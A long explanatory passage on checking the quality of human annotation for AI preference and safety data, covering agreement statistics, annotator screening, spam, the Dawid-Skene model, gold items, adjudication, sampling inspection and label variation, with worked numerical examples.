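A model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which individual annotators agree with each other. Lv and colleagues treat their experts' 71.4 per cent pairwise agreement as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels. But they test against majority votes, which are less noisy than one expert's choice, so a good model could exceed that bound.

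A majority vote doesn't correct a mistake that most annotators share. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

Suppose two workers compare 100 pairs in which one answer is honest and the other supports a false claim with an invented link. The false answer is in position A half the time. Neither worker opens the links, and both choose the false answer in the same 95 pairs and the honest one in the other five. Their agreement is 100 per cent and kappa is 1.00, but 95 of the 100 labels are wrong. Opening a few links would reveal the problem, but hiring a third worker who doesn't open them wouldn't.

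High agreement between a new label and existing ones doesn't show that the new label is correct either. *PADMÉ* recalculated alpha after replacing one human annotator at a time with the synthetic label in its data. On the filtered pairs, average alpha rose from 0.383 to 0.496. This suggests the synthetic label is closer to the typical human choice than individual annotators are to each other, but the typical choice may still be wrong.

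Low agreement doesn't prove that labels are bad. A pharmacist who correctly answers a question about ibuprofen lowers the agreement coefficient if most of the other annotators get it wrong. Annotators may also disagree because they hold different values, or because they are inconsistent and would answer differently if they saw the item again. All of these lower the coefficient, so a low value doesn't identify the cause.

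### What an agreement report must state

Anyone who wants to verify an agreement figure needs the individual labels and five pieces of information:

1. The items, including what counts as one item. *PairPref*'s annotators agreed on 87.7 per cent of decisions about whether a single reply was acceptable. They agreed on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62.0 per cent of situations.
2. The sampling method. *PairPref* drew 200 pairs so that all 45 of its preferences appeared, but had revised the situations in 107 of those pairs beforehand. It therefore warns that the results don't establish the correctness of its original 1,227 pairs.
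3. The coefficient, with any weights, and the table of counts behind it.
4. A confidence interval. A check of 5 per cent of *LegalRewardBench* covers about 67 pairs, so 80 per cent agreement has a margin of roughly 10 percentage points either way. The calculation must also allow for related items. Ranking nine answers produces 36 comparisons, but they all come from one person reading one prompt.
5. The exclusions, with the agreement before and after each one. The report should also state whether annotators labelled independently or had already discussed the items.

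When a paper reports enough detail, and not only kappa, readers can check one figure against another. Lv and colleagues report that 57.8 per cent of their comparisons were unanimous. With three votes per comparison, all three pairs of experts agree in a unanimous case and one pair agrees in a two-to-one split. Average agreement between pairs should therefore be 57.8 + 42.2 / 3, or 71.9 per cent, slightly above the reported 71.4. The difference is too small to matter, and some comparisons may have had more than three votes, since the paper elsewhere gives the number as "at least 3".

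A short, checkable entry for the 100 safety labels could read: "100 random answers from one batch; two independent annotators; no exclusions; 92 per cent agreement; Cohen's kappa 0.29, 95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.65; both annotators marked 2 answers as unsafe, and only one marked each of another 8." The interval runs from worse-than-chance to "substantial" agreement, so a careful buyer would ask for a larger sample before accepting or rejecting the batch.

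## What do annotator qualification and quality control catch?

Annotators can agree closely and still be wrong, so developers also test candidates before hiring them, hide items with known answers in the work, and inspect samples of the labels. These checks are good at finding careless annotators and random slips, but much weaker at finding mistakes that most annotators share.

### Entry tests

OpenAI described its screening for InstructGPT in some detail. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates came through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data supplier Scale AI. OpenAI's researchers

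- compared the candidates' flags for sensitive text with their own;
- compared the candidates' rankings of model answers with their own;
- scored the answers that candidates wrote to sensitive prompts, from 1 to 7;
- asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech.

The cutoffs were 75 per cent agreement for the flags and rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. But these cutoffs were "soft", and the last criterion relied on self-assessment, so the researchers made the final choice subjectively. Someone checking the file could verify a candidate's scores but not the hiring decision.

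Two of the four criteria also measured how closely a candidate's judgments matched the researchers' own. If the researchers had preferred the reassuring answer about ibuprofen, a pharmacist who rejected it would have scored lower.

Short tests let some weak candidates through. Suppose the ranking test has 40 items and a pass mark of 30 matches, or 75 per cent. A candidate whose long-run match rate with the researchers is only 65 per cent would still pass about one time in eight. A qualification record should therefore state the number of items as well as the pass mark. The type of item matters too. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, point out that test items taken from the guideline show whether candidates have read and understood it, while new items are more demanding.

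Anthropic took the opposite approach in 2022. Its team banned a few crowdworkers for very poor work but did not filter the rest by agreement, according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026). The team hoped that a larger, more diverse dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with closer checks. This fit with letting workers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant. If a developer wants people's own preferences, rejecting everyone who disagrees with the researchers removes some of those preferences from the data.

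### Matching experts to tasks

Developers now also recruit specialists in large numbers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI labs. One reason is that people outside a field cannot always easily tell which of two answers is better. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a paper on a family of reward models, reports this difficulty for some pairs during annotation.

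Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature, follows one of them, a former journalist it calls Katya. An AI interviewer asked about her résumé, and she then had to accept a background check and install monitoring software. On her first project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria for those answers, and other workers reviewed the results. A supervisor then announced that the project was cancelled. A few days later, Mercor offered her a job grading chatbot conversations, with an onboarding call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

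An interview and a background check help establish who someone is and what they have done before, but they are weaker evidence that the person can apply a particular guideline. Writing criteria and grading conversations are also different tasks. A useful qualification record would name the task each test covered and include later results. Periodic retests can reveal rules an annotator has forgotten, but someone who passes in the morning may still label badly when tired that night.

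Self-declared expertise is an even weaker qualification. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), 73 people decided whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, generic or a reference to one specific person. Crowdworkers who claimed skills in "English language" were right 68.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.0 per cent for those who didn't. Seven local students recruited for their good results in linguistics classes were right 80.8 per cent of the time, but the group was too small for the difference from the crowdworkers to be statistically significant. Hartmann suspects that the crowdsourcing platform's category was too vague to identify linguists.

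### Spam and false credentials

Some annotators don't try to do the task. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) again used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to outline surgical instruments. They admitted only workers with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a 98 per cent acceptance rate, which is stricter than usual. About 20 per cent of the annotated images were still spam, meaning deliberately poor work done to collect the payment. One warning sign was speed, since nobody could read the instructions and outline several images in 17 seconds. But spammers can wait before submitting, so an experienced engineer also looked at every image.

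Four annotation companies that employ their annotators directly, in shared offices, did the same job and delivered no spam. They charged between 24.5 and 81.5 per cent of what the work cost on Mechanical Turk.

Hiring a company does not guarantee quality, however, particularly if the company relies on freelancers. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarises an investigation by the magazine *Inc.* into Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. Specialists were supposed to staff the programme, called "Bulba Experts", but internal documents describe contributors who submitted gibberish, false information and text from ChatGPT. A former manager told *Inc.* that clients required certain degrees but nobody verified them, and that 800 spammers once joined the manager's team at the same time. Some spammers whom Scale AI caught reportedly came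 back by using a VPN to hide their location. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before data reached customers.

TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes Scale AI spreadsheets that labelled contractors "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating", and others that named people the company had "mistakenly banned". The files were publicly accessible, and contractors said that anyone with the link could edit some of them. A checker couldn't rely on any qualification records that strangers could edit this way.

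Scale AI now promises customers "verified domain experts". Verification means collecting more information about workers, which has led to disputes. In October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints about identity checks and screen monitoring at Outlier, Scale AI's platform for freelancers. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Scale AI rejects the allegations and that regulators have not found any wrongdoing. Monitoring also has to cover undisclosed use of chatbots. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI contractors recently lost their jobs for this.

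A high rejection rate doesn't always mean spam. Hartmann discarded 23 of the 41 crowdworkers who had claimed expertise, and blamed inattentiveness. But Hartmann first removed everyone who scored below chance on a few attention checks, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. Of the 48 people screened (the 41 crowdworkers and seven students), 20 remained. About 40 must therefore have passed the attention checks, so at most eight or nine crowdworkers can have failed them. The other crowdworkers were discarded in the second step, which would remove half of any group, however attentive.

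Dropping workers also raised the price of 100 labels, from $40.98 to $93.33 when Hartmann counted only the labels from those who remained. Dropping eight crowdworkers would have raised it to about $51.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

A project often has no trusted answers to check annotators against. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a model for this situation. It estimates each annotator's error rates and the likely true labels together, from the pattern of who agrees with whom.

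Suppose a pharmacist and two laypeople mark the same 1,000 answers about drug combinations as safe or unsafe, and half of the answers are really unsafe. The pharmacist agrees with each layperson on 725 answers, and the laypeople agree with each other on 625. If annotators 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and make their mistakes independently, then their agreement rate a₁₂ satisfies:

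2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The left side is 0.45 for the pharmacist paired with either layperson, and 0.25 for the two laypeople. Multiplying the pharmacist's two values and dividing by the laypeople's value gives the square of the pharmacist's term, which is 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.25, or 0.81. Assuming all three do better than chance, the pharmacist's term is 0.9 and each layperson's is 0.45 / 0.9, or 0.5. These terms give accuracies of 95 per cent for the pharmacist and 75 per cent for each layperson, calculated without an answer key.

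These rates can then be used to resolve disagreements between annotators. If the pharmacist marks an answer unsafe and both laypeople mark it safe, the majority label is "safe". The probability of getting these three labels is 0.95 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.059, for an unsafe answer and 0.05 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.028, for a safe one. The probability that the answer is unsafe is therefore 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.028), or 68 per cent.

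The full model gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true label, because someone may miss unsafe answers but seldom raise a false alarm. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the two steps that a computer repeats until the estimates settle. One step estimates the probability of each possible true label k for an item:

P(k | labels) ∝ π_k × Π θ_m(j_m | k)

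Here π_k is the share of items whose true label is k, j_m is the label that annotator m gave, and θ_m(j | k) is the probability that this annotator gives label j when the true label is k. The product runs over all annotators. The other step recalculates π_k and θ_m by counting labels, with each item weighted by those probabilities.

The product is valid only if annotators' mistakes are independent given the true label. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) states this assumption. Suppose the two laypeople both trust a reassuring tone, so they make exactly the same mistakes. Each is still right 75 per cent of the time and agrees with the pharmacist on 725 answers, but they now agree with each other on all 1,000. The same arithmetic then gives an estimated accuracy of 100 per cent for the laypeople and 72.5 per cent for the pharmacist,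 so the project would give most weight to the laypeople, despite their shared mistakes.

The Dawid-Skene model also needs a true label, because an error rate has no meaning without one, and many preference pairs have none. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), which assesses preference annotators, therefore uses the probability that people prefer one answer to the other. *AGORA* (2026), which combines ratings from several AI judges, shows that the model is also misspecified for scores when quality varies continuously, because it assigns each item to one of a few classes. Applied to ordinary preferences, the model would give less weight to annotators with unusual values, as if they were careless.

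### What dataset creators report

The model is well known but little used. Klie and colleagues read 591 papers that introduced text datasets, and found only two that used it. In about 300 of the papers, people had written or labelled the data, and these papers reported the following controls:

| Control | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Minimum record of past work on the platform | 26% |
| Qualification test | 18% |
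| Annotator training | 18% |
| Items with known answers | 9% |
| Agreement statistic | 52% |
| Error rate from inspection | 18% |
| Majority vote | 34% of those that could combine labels |
| Adjudication by a person | 14% of those that could combine labels |

Klie and colleagues rated the quality management as excellent in about 25 per cent of these papers, sufficient in 45 per cent and subpar in 30 per cent. The subpar papers reported no quality management beyond combining several labels per item. One person made all the ratings, although he went through the papers several times. Some teams may have done checks that they didn't mention, but an unreported check is of little use to someone deciding whether to accept a dataset. The papers came from leading conferences and journals, so ordinary datasets are probably worse.

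### Gold items

A gold item has a trusted label, usually from an expert, and the project mixes it into an annotator's ordinary work. The annotator's results on gold items can lead to retraining, relabelling or dismissal. Because the annotator doesn't know which items are gold, they also work as a continuous retest.

A few attention checks are not enough to catch random clicking reliably. Hartmann's checks were four comments whose meaning became clear only when the annotator opened the surrounding Reddit thread. Annotators failed if they scored below chance, which with three categories means getting none or one of the four right. Someone clicking at random would pass 41 per cent of the time. An attentive annotator who is right 70 per cent of the time on such items would fail about 8 per cent of the time.

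Gold items can also provide known labels for the Dawid-Skene model. *VGGSounder* (2025), a test of how well models understand video and sound, held the true labels of its gold items fixed in the model and used each annotator's errors on those items as a starting point. Each gold item had five independent annotations. Gold labels were even more necessary in the GitHub study, which had 400 of them but only two annotators, both language models. The rate at which the two agreed wasn't enough to determine how accurate each one was.

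The errors that gold items can catch depend on how the project chose the items. If the better answer is the longer one in every gold pair, an annotator who always picks the longer answer gets a perfect score. Gold pairs should therefore include some where the shorter answer is better, and a checker needs to see the pairs to confirm that they do.

The trusted labels may also be wrong. Hartmann's instructions classed "they" as plural when it referred to "everyone" or "no one", but many participants chose "generic", and their comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. A project that had used such items as gold items would have penalised people for choosing "generic", even though they had noticed a flaw in the guideline.

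### Repeated labelling

In repeated labelling, several people label each item and the project typically keeps the most common label. This can work well even when individual annotators are mediocre. In Hartmann's study, the majority vote of all 48 students and self-declared experts was right 86.2 per cent of the time, while the 20 people who passed the selection averaged 78.5 per cent.

The method relies on errors that don't all favour the same kind of answer. Suppose answer A is short, answer B is long, A is better, and 70 per cent of people who judge carefully prefer it. If 20 per cent of labels flip at random, the share for A is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 62 per cent. If 30 per cent of annotators instead always choose the longer answer and the rest judge carefully, the share for A is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent.

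| Source of error | Labels for A | Chance that a majority of 101 annotators chooses A | Score gap in the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | Over 99% | 0.85 |
| 20% of labels flip at random | 62% | 99% | 0.49 |
| 30% of annotators always choose the longer answer | 49% | 42% | −0.04 |

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula. Random flips weaken the signal considerably but leave A ahead. The length habit reverses the order, and collecting more labels makes this worse. With 10,001 annotators, the chance of a majority for A falls to about 2 per cent. The order reverses once more than about 29 per cent of annotators have the habit.

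### Adjudication

When annotators disagree, a project can ask a more experienced person or a panel of experts to decide on the label. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) had an expert panel review 1,934 randomly chosen images from ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. At least two experts reviewed each image, spending an average of 67 seconds per label compared with 5 seconds for crowdworkers. They agreed on 77 per cent of the images, and the whole panel discussed the rest until it reached a consensus.

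An adjudicator who receives only disputed items never sees the ones that every annotator got wrong. Suppose nine in ten annotators would prefer the wrong one of two answers about ibuprofen. If three annotators label the pair, all three would choose the wrong answer 73 per cent of the time, and a pharmacist who settles disputes would see only about a quarter of such pairs. She would find many more of these errors if she also received a random sample of unanimous items.

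The file should keep the original labels alongside the adjudicator's decision, because a checker needs both to see how often annotators disagreed and whom the adjudicator overruled. Klie and colleagues could not tell how the dataset creators had reached the final label in 46 per cent of the papers where adjudication was applicable.

### Sampling inspection

Inspecting a random sample is the most direct way to estimate how many labels are wrong, provided that the inspector can recognise a wrong one. The simplest rule is to accept a batch if the sample contains no defects. If 5 per cent of the labels in a large batch are defective, the probability of drawing 59 without a defect is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 per cent. A sample of 59 with no defects therefore rules out a defect rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. China's GB/T 45674 sets the same 5 per cent limit for safety batches. Ruling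 out a rate of 1 per cent or more at the same confidence takes 299 labels with no defects.

These figures assume that the inspector finds every defect in the sample. If she misses half, a batch with 5 per cent defects looks like one with 2.5 per cent, and she needs 119 clean items instead of 59. The project can estimate how many defects she misses by planting known errors in her sample.

A rule that tolerates no defects also often rejects good batches. A batch with a defect rate of only 1 per cent has a 45 per cent chance of failing, because a single bad label among the 59 inspected is enough to reject it. Inspecting 93 items and allowing one defect gives the same protection against a defect rate of 5 per cent, and reduces the chance of rejecting the good batch to 24 per cent. The project has to choose its rule before drawing the sample.

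Dataset creators seldom calculate the sample size they need to estimate an error rate. Klie and colleagues looked at 80 published error rates and found no justification for the sample size behind any of them. The median sample was 200 items, and the sizes were often round numbers or fixed percentages of the data. Klie and colleagues recommend checking at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and reporting a confidence interval.

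Klie and colleagues' main warning is TACRED, a dataset of sentences labelled with how two people or things in each sentence are related. Its creators inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7 per cent were wrong. A later team inspected every item and found that 23.9 per cent were wrong. Sample size can't explain this difference, although Klie and colleagues take it as an argument for larger samples. At a true error rate of 23.9 per cent, a random sample of 300 should contain about 72 errors, and the chance of finding only 20 is negligible. Either the original inspectors missed about seven in ten errors, or the two teams counted different things as errors, or the sample wasn't random. A larger sample, chosen and checked the same way, would have narrowed the confidence interval without fixing any of these problems.

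### Automatic error detection

Software that uses a method called confident learning can help inspectors decide which labels to check. The method uses a model's predictions to find labels that are probably wrong. A developer trains the model on part of the data and has it predict the labels of the rest, repeating this until every item has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. The method then compares the predictions with the given labels to estimate how often annotators mistake each class for each other class, such as tigers for cheetahs. If the estimate implies that 1,000 labels are wrong, the method flags the 1,000 items whose given labels have the lowest predicted probability relative to the most likely alternative.

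Northcutt and colleagues used an algorithm to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Crowdworkers then checked the flagged items, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. Five people looked at each item, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three supported it. On average, 51 per cent of the flagged labels were wrong. The average error rate across the ten test sets was therefore at least 3.3 per cent, ranging from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to 10 per cent for quick sketches.

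For ImageNet, the method flagged 5,440 of 50,000 images, and the crowdworkers confirmed 2,916 errors, or about 6 per cent of the test set. But the experts also checked images that the method had not flagged and found that 16 per cent of those labels were wrong. That raises the total to about 20 per cent, so the method had found less than a third of the errors. The total includes many images whose labels were only incomplete. Both the given label and an alternative fitted in 9 per cent of the unflagged images, while the alternative was clearly right and the given label wrong in only 3 per cent.

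Checking flagged items first is still a good use of a limited budget, since they were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong as the others. But a log showing that a team corrected every flagged label is weak evidence that the rest of the dataset is correct.

Most of the confirmed errors were systematic, and large models had learned to reproduce them. On the mislabelled ImageNet images, the large model NASNet ranked first of 34 against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first. The ranking on the whole test set hardly changed. A model that has learned the annotators' mistake will give the wrong label a high probability, so confident learning is unlikely to flag it.

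The method also assumes that mistakes depend only on an item's true class. An annotator who always picks the longer answer breaks this assumption, because their mistakes also depend on which answer is longer.

### Whether extra quality assurance pays

Annotation companies usually also have experienced staff review every label and change the ones they think are wrong. Rädsch and colleagues measured the effect of this review using outlines from before and after it, which they obtained from the four companies through a software supplier. Their data covered 57,648 outlined images, 924 annotators and 34 reviewers.

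Each outline's score measured its overlap with a reference outline. When annotators and reviewers had the more detailed instructions, review did not change the median score at two companies and improved it by less than 2 per cent at the other two. Most of the severe errors, such as a missed instrument, remained. With minimal instructions, review made no substantial difference at any company, and more expensive companies were no better at reviewing. Annotators whose instructions included pictures did far better, even without review, than those who had poorer instructions and a reviewer.

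One likely reason is that reviewers worked from the same instructions as the annotators, and reviewers at such companies often train the annotators too, so they are likely to share the same misunderstandings. Review did help with some images that are hard for anyone, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments, so Rädsch and colleagues suggest focusing review on those images.

The study covers one type of image. It also can't show what would happen if companies stopped reviewing labels, because the annotators knew that someone would check their work and may have been more careful as a result. Buyers normally receive only the reviewed labels, so they can't tell whether the review they are paying for changes anything. They could find out by asking for a sample's labels from before and after review and having their own expert compare them.

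## What can be verified when annotators have no shared right answer?

Gold items, adjudication and sampling inspection only work if someone can recognise a wrong label, and for many preference pairs nobody can. Suppose a user writes, "My father is getting frail and wants me to give up my job to look after him. Should I?" Answer A advises her to keep the job and pay for a carer, while answer B suggests cutting her hours and sharing the care with her brother. Both answers are polite and factually sound. If 60 of 100 annotators choose A and 40 choose B, no expert could tell the 40 that they are wrong.

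### Three readings of a split vote

Developers have traditionally read such splits as error. People misread answers, get tired or click the wrong button, and if they do so at random, a majority vote usually recovers the right label. *VariErr NLI* (2024) supports this reading. Its annotators judged how the sentences in 500 pairs were logically related, and later reviewed their own labels and those of their colleagues. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 without the labels that the annotators who gave them no longer accepted, and to 0.69 without those that their peers rejected. The first rise is better evidence of error, because removing whatever other people reject raises agreement even when the minority is right. Some variation remained after both rounds, with an average of 1.28 different labels per item.

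The labelling process can also produce errors, which may leave a pattern over time. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) covers political texts in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. In every batch, annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more often than any other pair of labels, which makes sense because writers often criticise politicians indirectly. In batches 5 to 7, however, agreement fell because annotators confused all the labels more often. A checker can see this difference only if the file records each label's annotator and batch.

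Alternatively, the question may be ambiguous. The user hasn't said whether she can live without her salary, so one annotator may assume that she can and another that she can't. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) asked annotators to explain their labels, and the explanations often showed that they had answered different underlying questions. In about 13 per cent of the dataset, annotators gave the same label for different reasons, so agreement can hide ambiguity too. In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), Barbara Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement", because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right.

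Finally, annotators may disagree because they hold different values. *Truth Is a Lie* (Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty, 2015), an article on seven "myths" of human annotation, challenged the idea of a single correct label. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites it and a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues for the view that disagreement can carry moral and cultural meaning. Sorensen's paper set out a programme for "pluralistic alignment", building models that serve people with different values.

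*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best data for testing this view. In the study, 100 people in the US each rated the same 150 mostly borderline prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. A language model given 100 of a person's ratings predicted the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points, compared with about 25 when given only the group's average ratings. Part of the disagreement is therefore stable and personal, though some of it may only reflect how people use the scale, since someone who rates everything above 70 is easy to predict.

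*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using statistics. In its case study, stable differences between annotators accounted for much of the disagreement, and some pairs of annotators consistently agreed or disagreed with each other.

A real dataset probably contains all three kinds of disagreement, and each needs a different remedy. A team should correct errors, rewrite ambiguous questions, and decide how to represent differences in values.

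### Why only repeated items reveal the difference

The 60/40 split could come from an undecided group, where every annotator leans slightly towards A and picks it 60 per cent of the time. It could also come from a divided group, where 60 per cent of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B.

| | Undecided group | Divided group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for A | 60% | 60% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% |
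| Test-retest consistency | 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% | 100% |

With one label per person, a reward model can't distinguish the two groups. The small gap it learns in favour of A fairly summarises the undecided group but describes nobody in the divided group, where every annotator has a firm view.

Most real groups lie in between. If half the annotators pick A 90 per cent of the time and the other half 30 per cent, the overall share is again 60 per cent and agreement is still 52 per cent, but test-retest consistency is 70 per cent. If annotators choose independently each time, consistency exceeds agreement by twice the variance of their individual probabilities of picking A, so the gap measures how much annotators differ from one another.

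Annotators' apparent confidence is a poor substitute for this test, because a person can give one clear answer and then a different one a few days later. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators could choose several labels for an item but chose only one in 83 per cent of their responses. The paper concludes that much of the variation lies between individuals. That may be true, but the single-label responses don't show whether each person would choose the same label again.

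*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly tested whether people repeat their own choices. People compared two answers to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, with one answer drawing on personal information about them. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same answer 68 per cent of the time. Someone who picks their favourite 80 per cent of the time would be that consistent, because 0.8² + 0.2² is 0.68.

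Consistency was 73.9 per cent when people had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The researchers nevertheless used only the 291 clear preferences, out of 673, for their reward model.

If a retest shows two answers in the same order as before, an annotator who always clicks on the left-hand one will appear perfectly consistent. Reversing the order makes that annotator contradict every earlier choice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated pairs after a long delay with the answers in reverse order and still found high stability. But its annotators judged how similar the two answers were, and such judgments probably depend less on mood than preferences do.

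Reversing the order of the answers doesn't expose every habit. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will pass, and so will someone who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting". A high score shows that an annotator judges consistently, but the annotator may not be judging what the developer wanted to measure.

### Do the labels record preferences at all?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, that many labels don't reflect a preference. They draw on a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from constructed preferences, which people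 assemble on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, and from measurement artefacts, such as a misread scale.

They looked for these problems in PluriHarms and in PRISM, a dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. PRISM contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The participants mostly chose their own topics and scored each answer with a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100. They had no guideline on what made an answer good.

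Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms has a planned retest, so Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

In 44 of the PRISM pairs, the prompt, answer and model were identical. One participant wrote "Hello", received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 as constructed preferences, including the answer about West. They classified four others as measurement artefacts and one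 as a genuine but unsettled view.

Annotator inconsistency also reportedly affects safety judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. According to the paper, filtering out the inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

### How far the evidence goes

The 44 cases show that people sometimes score identical answers very differently, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical answers received similar scores. The greeting alone may account for three of the 44, since its three scores make three pairs. The scores may also depend on the other answers on the screen, because PRISM participants rated up to four at once. Kirk and colleagues warn that the slider adds some noise to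 each person's scores.

The rates of 19.9 and 35.7 per cent are harder to interpret, because similar prompts aren't the same as repeated ones. For 70 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, the prompts were identical but the answers weren't, so a different score may have been justified. A robustness check in the paper's appendix found a rate of 54.9 per cent in a wider pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which pairs are included.

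The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves considered one prompt more harmful than the other in four of those pairs. By the definitions in their appendix, the annotator had correctly scored the more harmful prompt higher in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings.

The other three pairs are better evidence, because the researchers judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent. Annotators' paired ratings on these differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

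The figure of 18.6 per cent also needs correcting, because it appears to be the sum of two separate results. In the appendix's simulated panels of five annotators, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11. The total is 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators would flip the verdict on 11.3 per cent of prompts.

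The definition of consistency behind this result is also questionable. An annotator counts as inconsistent if their ratings vary widely among prompts on the same theme, such as privacy, relative to the variation in their ratings overall. The definition doesn't involve retesting. Prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous, so someone who judges each one on its details could look inconsistent, while someone who rates them all as harmful would look reliable. This might partly explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter.

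One objection Ghafouri and colleagues discuss is that richer noise models, with separate parameters for each annotator and item, could account for the inconsistency. They reply that the types of response need different treatment, since a non-attitude contains no information about values while a constructed preference contains some. They accept that if someone chooses A in 75 per cent of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference in training. A richer model would still need repeated items or strong assumptions to distinguish an undecided annotator from one with unusual views.

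Inattention seems to explain some of the annotators' inconsistencies. For example, one participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that they vary with the wording and type of content. The second point is more convincing, because passing a few checks proves little.

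The paper argues that errors don't average out in practice, because the inconsistency in PluriHarms leans towards more lenient harm ratings. This argument is only as strong as the paper's measure of consistency. The paper also acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

### What pooling hides

Pooling annotators' choices loses information even when every annotator has a stable preference. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed.

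Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of the students who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention it less. Suppose reading about the grant lowers the benefit by 1 point for 80 per cent of students and raises it by 10 points for the other 20 per cent. The average student gains 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2 points, but 80 per cent of choices favour leaving the grant out.

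The file records which answer each student preferred but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from such choices, however many there are. They also warn that giving more weight to the strongest preferences could be dangerous, because some people feel strongly about harmful things.

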